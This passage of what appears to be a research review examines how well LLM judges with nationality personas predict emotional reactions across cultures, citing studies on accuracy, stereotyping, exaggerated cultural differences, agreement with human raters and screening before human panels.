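A judge should also change its answers appropriately when the nationality in its prompt changes. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, tested this with 5,250 events from a 1990s survey, in which students in 15 countries described times when they felt a particular emotion, such as joy, shame or anger. GPT-4o and versions of Gemini, Claude, Mistral, Qwen2 and DeepSeek read every event 15 times, each time as a person from a different country, and chose from seven emotions. An answer counted as correct if it matched the student's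 emotion.

The writer's country affected accuracy much more than the persona did. GPT-4o was right about 62% of the time for events from China and about 80% for those from Austria and Malawi. Across personas, its average accuracy ranged only from 72% to 75%. The Chinese persona did somewhat better than average on Chinese events, at 67%. But across all 15 countries, GPT-4o averaged 74% when the persona came from the same country as the writer, the same as its average for all pairings.

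These results can't show whether people have an in-group advantage, because the readers were prompted models rather than people from the 15 countries. Even the low score for Chinese events could partly reflect their translation into English.

The scoring also makes the effect of a persona harder to judge. Turdubaeva and Lee asked the model what the persona would feel in the situation, then compared the answer with what the writer had felt. If Zambians and Swedes react differently to an argument with a friend, a model that correctly predicted a Zambian's reaction would lose points when the writer was a Swede.

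### Stereotypes and exaggerated differences

When a persona does change a model's answers, the change may come from a stereotype. *From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) tested four fairly small models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B) with 110 nationality personas on events from the same survey. The models attributed shame more often to people from the Asia-Pacific region, and fear and joy more often to Africans. These results are compatible with the small effect of personas on GPT-4o's accuracy, because even small differences can be statistically significant with more than 840,000 combinations of event and persona.

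Llama's explanations show how a stereotype can affect an answer. In a scenario about a heated discussion with a spouse over a new house, it chose shame for a Chinese persona, and its explanation referred to Confucian values of family unity. For an American persona, it chose anxiety about the relationship. Some Chinese people may well feel ashamed after such an argument, but a model that always answers this way leaves out people who would only be annoyed.

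Kamruzzaman and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the emotions that the original writers had reported. Accuracy ranged by country from 85% to 98% for joy, but only from 20% to 65% for shame and from 33% to 66% for anger. An evaluator might therefore get plausible answers about a cheerful message but poor ones about an apology.

A persona can also make countries look too different or too similar. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, used four open-weight models to simulate answers to surveys about values and personality. They measured how far each country's answers lay from the average of all the countries, and compared this with the same measure for real people. A figure of 100% means the simulated countries differed as much as the real ones.

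Personas that gave only a country produced figures of 184% to 501%, while personas with detailed biographies produced 14% to 59%. Because the measure grows roughly with the square of the differences, the differences themselves were about 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as they should have been with the country-only personas, and about 0.4 to 0.8 times as large with the detailed ones.

Errors of this size could change which system an evaluator chooses. Suppose system A leads by 0.5 points in one country and trails by 0.1 in another. If a judge with detailed personas got A's average lead right but halved the difference between the countries, A would appear to lead by 0.35 points in the first country and 0.05 in the second, and the evaluator would choose it for both.

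The detailed personas usually matched each country's real answers more closely than the simple ones did. An evaluator who checked one country at a time would therefore probably choose the detailed personas, even though they removed most of the differences between countries. Chae and colleagues drew the biographical details from the same list for every country, which may have caused some of that loss. Biographies that reflect each country's population might do better.

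Extra detail doesn't necessarily let a model predict what a particular person will say, either. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites 19 studies that built simulated versions of real people from extensive data about them. The simulated and real answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2.

Models can do better at predicting which countries will score higher. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), simulated averages for the 27 EU countries correlated with the real averages at 0.60 to 0.73 for Claude and Gemini on three survey measures, and at 0.19 to 0.48 for GPT. Such predictions could help a company decide where to recruit its first panels, but correlations of this size leave room for large errors about individual countries.

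### Scenarios that divide speakers of different languages

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents CEDAR, a benchmark of situations that may cause different emotions in different cultures. White lanterns, for instance, may suggest mourning to people in East Asia and a peaceful or festive evening to people elsewhere. The benchmark has 1,166 written scenarios and 400 with images in each of seven languages. At least five native speakers of each language labelled every scenario with one of 14 emotions.

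The researchers tested 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini had the best average, matching the native speakers' majority label for 47% of the written scenarios and 41% of those with images. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so the models had some relevant knowledge. A perfect score isn't a realistic standard, since individual native speakers don't always agree with the majority.

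Dai and colleagues also made the test difficult on purpose. They asked three models to predict the emotion in each language and removed scenarios for which the predictions were the same in every language. The scores therefore don't show how often a judge would be wrong about ordinary chatbot replies.

The models chose high-arousal emotions, such as surprise, too often and low-arousal ones, such as contentment, too rarely. A model with this bias, used as a rater, might miss the calm pleasure that a developer wants a voice or message to convey.

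As with the Latin American personas, prompts in the local language could make the answers worse. On the Japanese scenarios with images, one Gemma model was right 30% of the time when prompted in Japanese, 44% in English and 39% in Arabic.

### Agreement with human raters

LLM judges have done better when they rated emotional language directly, without a persona. In *REGARD*, Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe, in Russian, people, places and events from post-Soviet countries. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rated the emotion in the descriptions. The researchers compared the judges' average ratings with those of 15 human annotators, who provided three ratings for each of 300 descriptions.

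The correlation was 0.85 for valence and 0.57 for arousal. The human annotators also agreed with each other much less about arousal, which limits how closely any judge could match their average. The two judges often disagreed about how intense a description was, but they ranked the 19 models by average intensity in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.93). Automatic predictors of speech ratings are also more reliable for whole systems than for single clips.

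These results are good evidence that a judge can classify a Russian text as positive or negative, but not that it can imitate readers from a particular country, because the paper doesn't give the annotators' nationality. Chetvergov and colleagues recommend testing the judges against a wider panel from across the region. Polite wording could also skew the judges' scores. The judges gave one text about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan 0.90 for valence on a scale from 0 to 1, while people gave it 0.43 because they noticed its ambivalence.

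Judges also do well when they have a written rule to apply. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges decided whether a response fitted a documented cultural norm, and human annotators agreed with them about 86% of the time. If a bank in Japan has rules for how its staff should apologise, a judge could probably find many of the chatbot replies that break them. It would be much harder for the judge to tell whether customers like the rules.

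Chorna (2026), in *SPLIT*, came closer to rating a chatbot's emotional displays. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged replies to people who were stressed, lonely or displaced from their homes. A native Ukrainian speaker rated 300 of the replies, some in English and some in Ukrainian. The models agreed weakly with the human rater about empathy and diverged on whether the replies suited the user's cultural background. With only one human rater, the study can't show whether the models' ratings or the person's were unusual.

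### Newer models

Most of these models have successors, and a more capable model may know more about how people in other countries react. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and three other judges rated illustrated AI stories about everyday life with diabetes. Nineteen people from five African communities rated how well the stories fitted their own community.

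The judges' scores correlated strongly with human scores for the Luo, at 0.82 to 0.89, and fairly strongly for the Hausa, at 0.67 to 0.80. For the AmaXhosa, no judge's scores correlated significantly with people's. For the Xichangana community in Mozambique, the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points too high on a 100-point scale. The human panels were small, but a company that had tested its judge only with Luo raters would have trusted it far too much elsewhere.

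*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested personas on six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by comparing the models' ratings of images of food, fashion and buildings with those of five American and five Chinese annotators. A persona from the same culture as the image reduced the average error against that culture's annotators from 1.09 to 0.81 points on a five-point scale. An error of 0.81 is still larger than most of the differences between chatbots or voices that evaluators want to detect.

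The models also rarely gave low ratings. On images that the Americans rated 2 or lower on average, the models gave a 1 or a 2 less than a quarter of the time. Giving the models American personas raised that share only to between 22% and 27%, and showing them examples of human ratings didn't solve the problem. If models overrate emotional displays in the same way, a developer who relies on them could miss the displays that users dislike most.

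Both studies used newer models but asked about culture in general, so researchers still need to repeat the emotion tests with current ones.

### Screening before human raters

A language model can still make a small human panel more useful. Before recruiting anyone in Japan, an evaluator could ask several models how Japanese users might misread each message, emoji or gesture, then show Japanese raters the doubtful ones first. Dai and colleagues similarly used models to select scenarios for CEDAR, but relied on native speakers for the final labels.

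The evaluator should ask the judge for alternative interpretations and not rely only on how certain it seems. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared the uncertainty in models' emotion labels with disagreement between human annotators. Unless the models had extra training on similar data, their uncertainty reflected this disagreement only to a limited extent.

Local raters should also see a random sample of the messages that the judge considers harmless. Suppose the judge flags 40 of 200 messages, and the evaluator has time to test 60. She could test all 40 and a random 20 of the other 160. If the Japanese raters object to five of those 20, the judge has probably missed about 40 problems among the 160 unflagged messages, and the evaluator should stop using it to decide which messages human raters see.

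The evidence doesn't support using a persona to choose between two systems whose scores are close, to set a pass mark, or to conclude that two countries agree. It also doesn't support using the spread of a judge's answers to decide how many human raters to recruit. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's had a standard deviation of 0.5, an evaluator who relied on the judge would recruit 11 raters per pool to detect an interaction of 0.6, instead of the 44 needed.
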